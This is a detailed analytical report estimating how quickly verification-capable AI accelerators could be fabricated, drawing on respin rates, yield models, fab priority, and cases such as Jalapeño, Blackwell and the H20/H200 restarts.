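An emulator reproduces the chip's logic but not its physics. Only real chips show how far the voltage sags when thousands of circuits start work at once, how heat spreads through the package, or how much one die differs from the next. Voltage attacks can also be tested only on real hardware. Checks before fabrication can miss logical faults too. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* warns that a design can pass formal proofs and start its software in emulation, yet fail when its parts interact under real conditions. Bring-up sometimes exposes an unwritten assumption that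 one team made about another's work.

### What a respin repeats

The quickest repair is a change to the firmware. Designers also build in switches that can turn off features they are unsure of, so that a fault in one doesn't disable the whole chip. Verification circuits make this harder, because a switch that turns off a faulty security check could also help someone cheat. The factory would have to lock such switches when it closes test access.

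If the silicon itself has to change, the delay depends on the lowest layer affected. A fix that changes only the wiring, which is made last, can use wafers that already have transistors. Designers prepare for this by scattering spare logic gates over the chip. New wiring can connect a few of them to correct a mistake.

The program can ask the fab to hold part of the first lot just before the wiring layers, when a protective film covers the surface and the wafers can safely wait. If bring-up reveals a wiring fault, the fab finishes those wafers with corrected masks. A change to the transistors requires starting new wafers, even if it alters only one mask.

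The table uses the earlier estimates of 0.4 to 0.8 days per layer for a hot lot and 1 to 1.5 for an ordinary one. It assumes a process with 81 layers, of which the last 41 are wiring.

| What changes | Layers to process | Days in fab as a hot lot | Days in fab at ordinary speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 81 | 32–65 | 81–122 |
| Wiring from the bottom up | 41 | 16–33 | 41–62 |
| Upper half of the wiring only | 21 | 8–17 | 21–32 |

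Holding wafers roughly halves the fab time for a wiring fix but leaves fewer samples from the first lot. Every respin also needs time for new masks, packaging and tests. First, engineers have to find the cause and check that the correction doesn't break something else, which could take longer than the shortest trips in the table.

Some companies start the next version before they have finished testing the first, as OpenAI seems to have done with its Jalapeño accelerator.

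### How often the first version works

The best-known figures on respins come from a survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, a market research firm. Siemens' *Part 12* (2022) explains that the survey counts the versions, or spins, that a project makes before production, so first-silicon success means that the first version went into production without a respin. According to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on ordinary chip projects reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024.

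The sample is fairly small. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on such projects and 284 on FPGAs, chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is 16 people, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 7%. The sample still suits the question, because participation was particularly strong from projects on processors, GPUs and AI accelerators.

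For about 20 years the rate was around 30%, and it fell to 24% in 2022. In 2024 the survey began finding participants through a commercial sample provider instead of industry mailing lists. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* cautions against treating results from before and after this change as equivalent, and adds that many people skipped certain questions in 2024. Part of the long decline may therefore come from a change in who answered. Siemens also sells tools for finding design errors, so it benefits when the problem looks serious.

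The decline has been especially steep among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, such as carmakers and cloud companies, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. A government project with a newly assembled team would probably be more like these companies than like Nvidia.

Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another maker of design tools, as saying that some large chipmakers plan for up to four respins, or five passes through the fab. No company plans for anything close to the 20 passes that a program would need on average if every pass had an independent 5% chance of success (1/0.05 = 20). At 60 days each, the fab work alone for 20 passes would take more than three years.

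The calculation fails partly because many first versions are usable. A company may respin a chip to raise yield, save power or add a feature, and the survey counts the project as a failure even if the first chips ran well. Jalapeño's first version, for example, reached its intended speed and power in the lab.

Later versions also have better chances, because they start from a design that mostly works and from measurements of real chips. In its 2018 survey, Siemens found that success with the second version had improved while success with the first had declined. Suppose 5% of projects succeed at the first attempt, half of the rest at the second, and 80% of those remaining at each later attempt. The average number of passes is then:

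1 + 0.95 + (0.95 × 0.5)/0.8 = 2.5

The 50% and 80% are assumptions, but they show how quickly the average falls when later passes succeed more often. A crash program could sensibly use the first version for samples and allow for one respin before volume production.

Schirrmeister also said that 70% of respins came from design errors due to changes in the specification. States still negotiating what their chips must verify could easily cause such errors. They can avoid many of these errors by settling the requirements well before tape-out and putting any rules they expect to change in firmware.

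### Blackwell's mask change

Nvidia shipped samples of its Blackwell GPU to customers in the quarter that ended in late July 2024. The Next Platform (2024) quotes Nvidia's chief financial officer as saying that the company then changed a mask to improve yield. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in late August that the change was complete and had required no functional changes to the design, according to CRN's *Nvidia*. Blackwell would count as a first-silicon failure by the survey's measure, even though customers already had usable samples.

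The Information reported that a design flaw would delay shipments of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by three months or more, according to Fortune (2024). Fierce Sensors reports that SemiAnalysis put the delay at about three months, with production starting in the middle of the fourth quarter instead of the middle of the third. Nvidia still expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in its fourth quarter.

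Three months is shorter than the roughly five to eight months that mask-making, fabrication and packaging take at ordinary speed, by the earlier estimates. Nvidia didn't say in its statement which layer it changed. It may have changed only the wiring, then completed wafers that were already partly built, or it may have started the repair well before outsiders heard about it. In either case, a yield problem can delay volume production for months without delaying the samples.

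### Why early wafers give few good chips

The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random. If A is the area of a die and D is the average number of such defects per unit of area, the share of dies with no defect is:

Y = e^(−A × D)

The table compares a die of one square centimeter with one the size of Jalapeño's, about 8.4 square centimeters. The last column assumes that spare cores can make up for defects in 70% of the die, so only defects in the other 30% are fatal.

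| Defects per square centimeter | Yield of a 1 cm² die | Yield of an 8.4 cm² die | Yield of an 8.4 cm² die with spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.5% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 19% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 43% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 66% | 88% |

A new process might start near the top of the table and move down as engineers find the sources of dirt and damage. Some defects aren't random. A shape in a new design may print badly on every wafer, or the transistors may come out slightly too slow. Engineers map where the dies fail, cut some open to look for the cause, and adjust a tool or change a mask.

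This work, called yield learning, depends on cycle time because engineers can't see the full effect of a change to an early step until the wafers are finished. If a pass takes 120 days, they can learn from about three successive passes a year. Shortening it to 60 days raises that to about six. They can also learn more from each pass by treating some wafers in a lot differently, for example with three slightly different exposures at a critical layer. Engineers can answer some questions earlier by measuring test structures partway through the process.

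Low yield hardly limits the supply of samples, but it greatly increases the wafers and time needed for volume production. With 28% yield, 60 dies per wafer and two dies per accelerator, a lot of 25 wafers still provides about 210 accelerators. At the same yield, a million accelerators would take nearly 120,000 wafers, instead of the 55,600 estimated earlier with 60% yield. On a tenth of TSMC's 3nm capacity, starting that many wafers would take about seven months instead of three and a half.

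A program can avoid most of this learning by choosing a mature process, because the foundry has already removed the common defects while making other customers' chips. It still has to deal with faults specific to its own design. Blackwell, for example, had its yield problem on an improved version of a 4nm process that Nvidia was already using.

### Recorded intervals

Few companies publish both a tape-out date and a shipping date. Jalapeño has the clearest record.

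Huang said in August 2025 that chips for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, had taped out and entered trial production, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia’s Huang Confirms Rubin Tapeout at TSMC*. Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from an older product to Rubin around the start of March 2026, according to a report relayed in TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026). Wafers started then at ordinary speed would have become finished accelerators between about mid-July and mid-October, though Nvidia may have started other Rubin wafers earlier.

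SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia’s Ramp* gives an example for the H100, a design already in production. If Nvidia ordered in March and TSMC started at once, Nvidia could ship finished baseboards, each with eight GPUs, in July. Server makers would then have to build the machines.

| Accelerator | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño | Tape-out, November 2025 | Samples running in the lab, June 2026 | 7 months |
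| Jalapeño | Tape-out, November 2025 | First deployment, planned for the end of 2026 | 13 months |
| Jalapeño | Tape-out, November 2025 | Most of its volume, expected in late 2027 | About 2 years |
| Rubin | Tape-out, by August 2025 | More TSMC capacity, March 2026 | About 7 months |
| Blackwell | Customer samples, May–July 2024 | Planned production ramp, November 2024–January 2025 | About 6 months, including the delay |
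| H100 | Start of wafers for an existing design | Finished baseboards | 4–5 months |

These are commercial schedules, and several of the later dates are plans. They suggest that volume shipments of a new accelerator usually begin at least a year after tape-out. Much of that time passes after the samples work, while the company orders wafers and waits for them.

A crash program could avoid most of this wait by starting volume wafers before it has tested the samples. Companies already do something similar with proven designs. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia once ordered H100 wafers long before it needed them and left them in TSMC's "die bank", a store of finished wafers, until packaging had room. With an untested design, a fault in the transistors could make all 55,600 wafers worthless, a loss of $1.1 billion at $20,000 each. The program could limit the risk by pausing the wafers before the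 wiring layers are added, until bring-up has found the first faults.

### Restarting a proven design

If an accelerator has already been in production, its masks exist and its software works. The time to restart production therefore measures the delay that remains when there is almost no design risk.

In July 2025, the US government assured Nvidia that it could resume selling the H20, a weaker GPU it had designed for China under US export rules. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told Chinese reporters that it took about nine months from placing wafer orders to delivering finished computing products, Engineering Review reports. This figure was never tested on the H20. Nvidia ordered 300,000 more from TSMC, but after Chinese authorities raised security concerns, it asked Foxconn, which assembles its products, to stop work, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO in Taipei to visit TSMC says in talks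 with US*.

Nine months is about twice the H100 interval. Memory could account for much of the difference. If new HBM takes 180 days, and packaging and test take another six to ten weeks, the total is seven to eight months before module or server assembly. The H100 figure is probably for chips whose memory was already on hand.

The H200, a more powerful GPU, is a second case. President Trump allowed its sale to China in December 2025, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Reuters reported that Nvidia had asked TSMC to make more and that work would start in the second quarter of 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). But according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), Nvidia had already produced about 250,000 more by early March, when it halted production because China had not approved the imports.

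That was only three months after Trump's decision, but fabrication, packaging and test take more than four months at ordinary speed, even on the shorter estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia had largely wound down production of this generation of GPUs. Nvidia therefore probably finished wafers or dies it already had. It could also get memory quickly because, as IFP points out, the H200 uses the same HBM stacks as Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, and Nvidia could move stacks from one product to the other without any change by its suppliers. This meant making fewer B200s, by IFP's estimate about 75,000 fewer for every 100,000 H200s.

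Huang announced another restart on March 17, 2026. Reuters found in May that no H200s had reached Chinese customers, and on July 14 a US official told Congress that "very few" had shipped, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August.

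The five months between the restart and those deliveries reflect the wait for permits rather than production time. Nvidia could have filled both orders from stock many times over. The United States required a license and a check of each shipment by an independent laboratory, while China wanted its companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers. A verification accelerator that has to cross the same borders would need similar permits, but governments could settle those while the wafers are still in the fab.

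## Estimates of the shortest schedule

The time from tape-out to working samples is the sum of four stages, and every respin adds another round of them:

T = m + f + p + b + k(r + m′ + f′ + p′ + b′)

- m is the time from tape-out until the first mask is ready.
- f is the lot's cycle time in the fab.
- p is packaging and test.
- b is bring-up, until the accelerator correctly runs a full AI model on the bench.
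- k is the number of respins.
- r is the time engineers need to find a fault, correct the design and check the correction.
- m′, f′, p′ and b′ are the same stages on a repeat pass, which may be shorter.

The formula assumes that memory, interposers, substrates and test boards are ready when the logic wafers arrive, and that the foundry has capacity for the wafers. If either assumption fails, the delay can be longer than any stage in the formula.

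### Values for the terms

The table gives each term in days. M marks a measured value, C marks a figure that companies, customers or trade groups have claimed, and A marks an assumption. The last three rows apply only to volume production.

| Term | Ordinary priority | Hot lots | Hand-carry lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| m, first mask | 12 (M) | 7 (A) | 7 (A) |
| f, wafer processing | 120 (C) | 65 (A) | 50 (A) |
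| p, packaging and test | 56 (A) | 21 (A) | 14 (A) |
| b, bring-up | 21 (A) | 21 (A) | 21 (A) |
| r, finding and fixing a fault | 30 (A) | 30 (A) | 30 (A) |
| m′, first corrected mask | 12 (M) | 7 (A) | 7 (A) |
| f′, full second pass | 120 (C) | 65 (A) | 50 (A) |
| p′, packaging and test | 56 (A) | 21 (A) | 14 (A) |
| b′, second bring-up | 14 (A) | 14 (A) | 14 (A) |
| w, spread of the volume batch | 15 (A) | 15 (A) | 15 (A) |
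| fᵥ, processing of volume wafers | 120 (C) | 65 (A) | 65 (A) |
| pᵥ, packaging and test in volume | 56 (A) | 28 (A) | 28 (A) |

Most of these are assumptions, though some are better supported than others. The 12 days for a mask come from industry surveys, and 120 days is the middle of the usual three to five months in the fab. The 65 and 50 days are the top and the middle of the range estimated earlier for expedited lots. The one top-priority 5nm lot with a reported time took about 60 days, so the 50-day figure depends on a smaller lot or a better run. Bring-up is the same in every column because priority in the fab doesn't speed up engineers' work in the lab. The value of r is closest to a guess, since a fault can take from an afternoon to a few months to find.

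The second finish line is 100,000 accelerators. A cautious program waits until its samples work before it starts the volume wafers, so it needs another trip through the fab and the packaging plant:

Tᵥ = T + w + fᵥ + pᵥ

At 18 accelerators per wafer, the order takes 5,556 wafers, or about 222 lots. A tenth of TSMC's 3nm capacity could start them in about 10 days. Packaging them on a tenth of its CoWoS capacity would take about 15 days. Packaging is the slower step, so w is 15 days. Server trials can run while the volume wafers are in the fab, so they add no time to the total.

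Hand-carry service handles too few lots to supply this order, so the hand-carry column shows the schedule if only the samples get top priority and the volume wafers run as hot lots.

### Three priorities, two finish lines

For hand-carried samples, the first pass takes 7 + 50 + 14 + 21 = 92 days, and a respin adds 30 + 7 + 50 + 14 + 14 = 115 days. The other totals follow the same method and are in days, with months in brackets.

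| Priority | Samples, no respin | Samples, one respin | 100,000, no respin | 100,000, one respin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 209 (6.9) | 441 (14.5) | 400 (13.2) | 632 (20.8) |
| Hot lots | 114 (3.8) | 251 (8.3) | 222 (7.3) | 359 (11.8) |
| Hand-carried samples, then hot lots | 92 (3.0) | 207 (6.8) | 200 (6.6) | 315 (10.4) |

Moving from ordinary priority to hot lots saves 95 days on the first samples. Upgrading again to hand-carry service saves only 22 more days, 15 of them in the fab. The second upgrade may still be worth buying because the premium on one lot is small.

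The three months estimated for the hand-carried pass could be anywhere from about two to four, provided the first version works. Samples would be ready in 5 + 35 + 10 + 14 = 64 days if every stage took the shortest time in its estimated range, and in 8 + 65 + 21 + 28 = 122 days if every stage took the longest.

A program that buys top priority but needs one respin has working samples after 207 days, compared with 209 days for an ordinary customer whose first version works.

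### Which input matters most

The fastest plan, with hand-carried samples, hot volume lots and no respin, would take 92 days for samples and 200 days for volume. The next table shows how many days each change to that plan would add to or subtract from those times.

| Change | Samples | 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Sample lot takes 35 or 65 days in the fab instead of 50 | −15 or +15 | −15 or +15 |
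| Volume lots take 50 or 80 days instead of 65 | 0 | −15 or +15 |
| Sample packaging takes 10 or 21 days instead of 14 | −4 or +7 | −4 or +7 |
| Bring-up takes 14 or 28 days instead of 21 | −7 or +7 | −7 or +7 |
| A wafer yields 6 accelerators instead of 18 | 0 | about +15 |
| Program books volume capacity only at tape-out | 0 | about +88 |
| One respin, wiring only | +90 | +90 |
| One respin, full pass | +115 | +115 |
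| Program orders new memory only at tape-out | +123 | +123 |

Uncertainty about any single stage changes the estimated schedule by at most about two weeks. Larger changes come from respins and late orders.

Getting the first version right would save more time than even a much faster fab. Avoiding a respin saves 115 days, while halving the hand-carried lot's 50 days would save 25 days with no respin and 50 with one. Holding wafers before the wiring layers has a limited benefit because it shortens only the respin's fab time, f′.

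The memory figure assumes that new stacks take 180 days, so the logic dies, finished on day 57, would wait 123 days for them. Volume wafers would also start late, on about day 180 instead of day 92, if the program booked capacity on the day of tape-out and the foundry wanted six months' notice. The program can avoid both delays by ordering and paying for memory and foundry capacity before tape-out, which is the cheapest way to shorten the schedule.

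A respin is harder to avoid by planning. In the Siemens survey described earlier, 95% of projects needed at least one. Synopsys' *Mastering AI Chip Complexity* (2025) reports that at least 58% of custom chips needed a respin in 2024. At 58%, the average time to 100,000 accelerators is 200 + 0.58 × 115 = 267 days, and at 95% it is 309 days. Even at the lower rate, a respin is more likely than not, so a program that promised delivery in 200 days would probably be late.

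### How the estimates compare with real schedules

The formula's estimate for the ordinary case fits the few published intervals fairly well. It gives m + f + p = 188 days, or 6.2 months. TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC in first half* (2025), relaying a Reuters report, puts the time from tape-out to a finished chip at about six months unless the customer pays extra for speed.

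OpenAI's Jalapeño chip provides a second check on the estimate. It taped out in November 2025, and Shan and colleagues wrote in late August 2026 that its engineers had spent only three months on bring-up with real silicon. The chips must have arrived around late May, six to seven months after tape-out. The match with the estimate may be partly luck, since OpenAI may have paid for priority at some stage.

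Jalapeño's schedule for volume production is longer than the formula's estimate. With one respin at ordinary priority, the formula gives 20.8 months for 100,000 accelerators, which would mean about August 2027. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027. The size of the order probably explains part of the gap, since OpenAI plans to deploy gigawatts of the chip and a single gigawatt could take 700,000 of them. The second version was in the fab by August 2026, so the respin doesn't seem to be holding production back.

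Nvidia's Rubin took 10 or 12 months to go from tape-out to first deliveries, depending on which tape-out is counted. Jensen Huang said in August 2025 that the chips had taped out, while Shan and colleagues date the tape-out of the complete package to October. Systems were starting to reach customers in August 2026. The formula gives 13 months for ordinary volume production, but that is the time to finish a batch of 100,000, and Nvidia's first shipments were presumably smaller.

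The H100 restart took four to five months from wafer start to finished boards, less than the formula's 120 + 56 = 176 days (about 5.8 months). But the H100 used a mature process, and the low ends of the ranges, 90 and 42 days, add up to 4.3 months.

Blackwell's delay of about three months is much shorter than the 232 days the formula gives for a full respin at ordinary priority. It would fit a change to the upper wiring on wafers that were already waiting, which would take 95 days (12 for a mask, 27 in the fab and 56 in packaging). That calculation leaves out r and b′, so it works only if Nvidia had found the fault before the reported delay began.

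No accelerator maker has published dates for a crash program, so the two expedited rows are based on simulations, a few remarks by people in the industry, and arithmetic. Their estimates could easily be a month too short, particularly for a team that has never run its own chips as hot lots.

### Starting volume wafers before the samples work

An urgent program could start the volume wafers as soon as it has masks, without waiting for the samples. The time saved depends on how far it processes those wafers before the samples pass on day 92.

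| Plan | 100,000 accelerators ready | Days saved | What a fault could waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the samples | Day 200 | 0 | No volume wafers |
| Stop the wafers before the wiring layers | Day 168 | 32 | Half-processed wafers, if the fault is in the transistors |
| Finish the wafers but don't package them | Day 135 | 65 | All the wafers |
| Run straight through | Day 115 | 85 | All the wafers, plus memory and packaging |

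Running straight through saves 20 days over the plan that holds the finished wafers, but it puts up to 800,000 memory stacks at risk, at eight per accelerator. With memory so scarce, the time saved isn't worth that risk. The third plan is more interesting because the volume wafers leave the fab a few days before the samples pass, so packaging can start as soon as the samples pass.

Whether it is worth the risk depends on the chance that the early wafers turn out to be usable. Call that chance q. Let C be the cost of the wafers, D the days saved and V the value of having the accelerators one day sooner. The program gains D × V if the wafers are good and loses C if they aren't, so it breaks even on average when:

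q × D × V = (1 − q) × C

Solving for q gives:

q = C/(C + D × V)

At an assumed price of $20,000 per 3nm wafer, doubled to $40,000 for a hot run, the 5,556 wafers cost $222 million. If an accelerator costs $30,000 and lasts four years, it costs its owner about $20 a day, so 100,000 of them are worth roughly $2 million a day in ordinary commercial terms. The value of 65 days is then $130 million, and the break-even chance is 222/(222 + 130) = 63%.

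The gamble is worse on N2, TSMC's newest process. Wccftech relays an estimate of $30,000 for an N2 wafer and a reported yield of 70%. If that yield is for dies of about one square centimeter, the simple yield model used earlier gives 41% for a die the size of Jalapeño's with spare cores. Each wafer would then provide about 12 accelerators, so 100,000 accelerators would require about 8,100 wafers. At a hot-run price of $60,000 each, the wafers would cost $488 million. They would also take longer to start. TweakTown's *TSMC is ramping up 2nm production* puts N2 output at 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If the order received a tenth of that output, starting all its wafers would take about 25 days.

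| Value of one day | Break-even chance on 3nm | Break-even chance on N2 |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 93% | 97% |
| $2 million | 63% | 79% |
| $10 million | 25% | 43% |
| $50 million | 6% | 13% |

The first row uses the price per day that one customer paid TSMC for top priority on a 5nm chip. A company that values time at that rate should wait for its samples unless it is nearly certain of the design. A government that believes an agreement may collapse without verified accelerators might value a day at $10 million or more, which makes the early start attractive even if the first version is more likely to fail than to work.

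The survey's 5% success rate is too low a value for q, because it leaves out first versions that were usable but still got a respin. Synopsys's figure would leave 42% of chips without a respin, and if q were 42%, the 3nm gamble would break even at $4.7 million a day. A verification chip could also fail because of a security flaw, which could make the wafers worthless for verification even if the chips compute perfectly. If the parties allow it, the program could still recover part of the cost by installing those chips in data centers that need no verification.

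### Published timelines for verification hardware

All of these estimates start from a finished design, but nobody has yet finished designing an accelerator that could verify a treaty between rivals. Several studies estimate how long such hardware would take. They use different start and end points, so anyone adding manufacturing time to their figures first needs to know what each one covers.

| Source | Hardware | Time | What the time covers |
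|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips or servers | 1–3 years | Design, implementation and testing |
| Scher and Thiergart | New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years | Everything until the new chips fill the world's stock |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chips that can run AI models but not train them | At least 2 years | Development and testing, with mass production extra |
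| Petrie and Aarne | Guarantee hardware built into accelerators | 3.7–7.9 years | From the manufacturer's first work until other accelerators are displaced |
| Ansari | On-chip metering of computation | 1.5–4 years | Development |

The first three rows come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Scher and Thiergart were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, but wrote in their own names. Their estimate of two to five years for new chips must include manufacturing, because replacing old chips requires it, but they don't give separate times for design and fabrication. They cite 2024 studies from the American think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), among other sources, for the warning that checking a chip's location remotely will probably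 need better protection against tampering.

Petrie and Aarne's estimate allots 2.7 to 3.9 years to the period after launch, when the new hardware gradually displaces older accelerators. That leaves one to four years for design and first manufacture together. One year is hard to reach because making 100,000 accelerators at ordinary priority takes 400 days even with no respin. With hand-carried samples and no respin, launching in one year would leave about five and a half months for design, or nine if "launch" means only working samples.

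Security review takes up much of the time before tape-out, and this kind of hardware needs more of it than a commercial chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls for a fully open-source design, so that every party can audit it, and an enclosure that withstands attacks by states. It says early versions may have to compromise on security. It also suggests that each guarantee processor disable its accelerator unless it regularly installs firmware updates, for example every three months. These updates would let states settle many of the rules after tape-out, which should remove one cause of respins, but they couldn't repair a weak enclosure or a flaw in the circuit that checks them.

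In 2025, funders were still looking for people to do the basic work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a request for proposals on hardware-enabled mechanisms that Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaking adviser, issued that year.

A forum post, *Compute Verification on Short Timelines*, doubts that verification circuits on the die are practical before 2030. It favors changes to circuit boards or firmware, which manufacturers can introduce partway through a product's production run. The schedule formula gives some idea of when that doubt is justified. Suppose design work starts in January 2027, the goal is 100,000 accelerators by January 2030, and the chip needs one respin. At ordinary priority, the design must tape out by April 2028, which leaves 15 months for all the engineering and security review. With hand-carried samples and hot volume lots, it can tape out as late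 as February 2029, which leaves almost 26 months.

Only the fastest retrofit in the table has an estimated development time of 15 months or less, while 26 months is within most of the estimated ranges. Priority in the fab could therefore determine whether on-die verification is possible this decade, mainly by giving the reviewers another ten months.

Retrofitting is still quicker, if its weaker security is acceptable. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be designed and tested in less than two years. A separate guarantee processor also needs much less performance than the accelerator it monitors, so a foundry could make it on an older process. At 28nm, an ordinary lot would take 40 to 75 days, about as long as a hot lot on a leading-edge process. The program also wouldn't have to replace the accelerators, which matters more for volume.

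### How much AI-assisted design would help

Most of these estimates date from 2024 and 2025, before AI did much of the work of designing chips, so they may already be out of date. Shibo Chen argues in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* (2026) that development could take a third as long as it does now. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that AI is cutting chip design cycles from 18–24 months to less than a year.

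The main evidence is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI took from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* notes that 18 to 24 months would normally count as fast for such a chip. In it, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, says his engineers ran hundreds of AI agents overnight to check the design, adjust circuits to meet their timing and shrink them. Other agents read the logs, worked out what had gone wrong and changed the settings for the next attempt. This suits the parts of chip design in which engineers spend weeks waiting for a tool to finish and then reading its output.

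The nine-month figure may understate how long the method takes, however. Counting back from November 2025 puts the start of the design in February 2025. According to TechNode, Reuters reported that same month that OpenAI expected to tape out its first chip by the middle of the year. Taiwan News described a 3nm chip with a systolic array (a grid of simple arithmetic units) and high-bandwidth memory, which sounds much like Jalapeño. Either OpenAI dropped an earlier design and started again with what it had learned, or its "initial design" began well after the project did. Shan and colleagues' count of about 16 months from the first hires may be a better guide for a new team.

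A government would also lack some of OpenAI's advantages. Futurum concludes that the result is achievable but not easy to copy, because Broadcom had spent a decade preparing the packaging and networking that Jalapeño used. Huxiu adds that most of the designs AI models could learn from stay inside chip companies.

Smaller cases suggest that AI also makes schedules more dependable. *Scaling AI for silicon* (devamazonaws, 2026), a repost from Microsoft, describes a verification team that lost a senior engineer at a critical moment. The team used AI tools to reconstruct what the engineer had been doing, and its schedule slipped by weeks instead of months. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved the designs of processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard. A guarantee processor would require similar work, since it should be a small general-purpose processor with a public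 design.

In the formula, AI shortens r and b. Shibo Chen writes that design faults that once took a month or two to fix now often take a week or two. After tape-out, OpenAI's engineers used AI to write much of Jalapeño's software. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the engineers got three AI models outside the original plan running at high performance within two months. Yet OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production in August, nine months after tape-out.

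Hand-carried samples with one respin take 207 days. If AI cut the time to find and fix the fault (r) from 30 days to 7, the first bring-up from 21 to 10 and the second from 14 to 7, the total would fall by 41 days, to 166. If the fix and both bring-ups took no time, two rounds of masks, wafers and packaging would still take 142 days.

AI hardly changes f for an expedited lot. In the simulated fab described earlier, neural-network scheduling saved hot lots less than half a day, and the processing steps are the same whoever designed the chip.

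The largest possible gain is in k, because a tool that prevented a full respin would save 115 days. But nobody has shown that AI-assisted designs need fewer respins. Fewer projects reported first-silicon success in 2026 than in 2024, even as AI tools spread, though the survey's sample is small and teams may be attempting harder chips in less time. A program that used AI to reach tape-out sooner but checked the design less could lose all the time it had saved.

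Faster design makes priority in the fab more valuable. In one example, a verification accelerator needs 18 months of design, then 10.4 months of manufacturing and bring-up to produce 100,000 units with one respin, using hand-carried samples and hot volume lots. Those 10.4 months are 37% of the total. If AI cuts design to six months, they are 63%, and the program takes 16 months. With the same six-month design but ordinary priority in the fab, the program would take 27 months, and manufacturing and bring-up would be 78% of it.

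Security review may not shrink as quickly as the rest of the design work. AI can search a circuit for weaknesses, and states could run their own models on a published design at the same time. But each state also has to trust the results, and it has reason to be wary of a chip that a rival's AI helped design, or of a rival's AI reporting that it found no weaknesses. Each government may still need months of review by people it trusts, even once the engineering takes only weeks.
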